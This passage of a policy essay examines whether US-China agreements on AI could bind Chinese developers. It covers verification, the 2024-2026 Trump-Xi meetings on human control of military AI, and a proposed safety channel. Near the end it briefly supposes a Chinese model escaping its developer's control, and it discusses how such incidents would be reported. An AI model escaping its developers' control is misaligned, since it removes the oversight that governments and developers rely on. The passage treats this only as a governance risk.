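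A third view is that no industrial structure helps without verification. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the United States and China would need to verify any agreement, because they do not trust each other and either might cheat if the other could not tell. This is the most convincing of the three views for a limit on frontier training, because Washington would need to know either that a single project had stopped or that a dozen companies had all stopped and no state laboratory was continuing.

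But the structure still affects how much verification costs and what happens after inspectors find a violation. A government with little power over its companies might confirm that one of them was cheating but be unable to stop it. Beijing's power to punish companies is therefore useful in an agreement, as long as outsiders can tell it where to look and check afterwards that it acted.

### What the November 2026 talks would require of companies

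Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The published accounts show no agreement that would limit what a Chinese or American company may train.

The meeting followed several earlier steps:

- In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported.
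- In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published at Tsinghua University.
- In September 2026, they agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI safety, as described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

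Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi differ in emphasis. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, in public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

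The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account the next day. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work.

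A rule like this applies to armed forces. Each commander-in-chief would give the order, military officers would have to obey it, and foreign inspectors could hardly check whether a person had made a decision or only approved what a machine recommended. A company that sells AI to the military might have to add a step for human approval. Apart from that, DeepSeek and OpenAI could both train models of any size and publish them.

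The understanding would therefore look the same whether China had one national project or a dozen competing companies, so it is no evidence of whether Beijing can bind its developers. Bessent himself said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The safety channel could eventually affect companies more than the military rule does. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, Beijing could warn Washington only after the developer told officials. A useful channel would therefore need a domestic rule on which incidents companies must report, how soon and to whom. A single national project might report straight to the leadership, which could also decide to keep the incident secret. With separate companies, more people would have to report promptly,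 but customers or outside researchers might notice the incident even if the developer said nothing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Any text from that meeting would start to test Beijing's control over its developers if it included a duty to report incidents, a register of large datacenters or a limit on the size of training runs.
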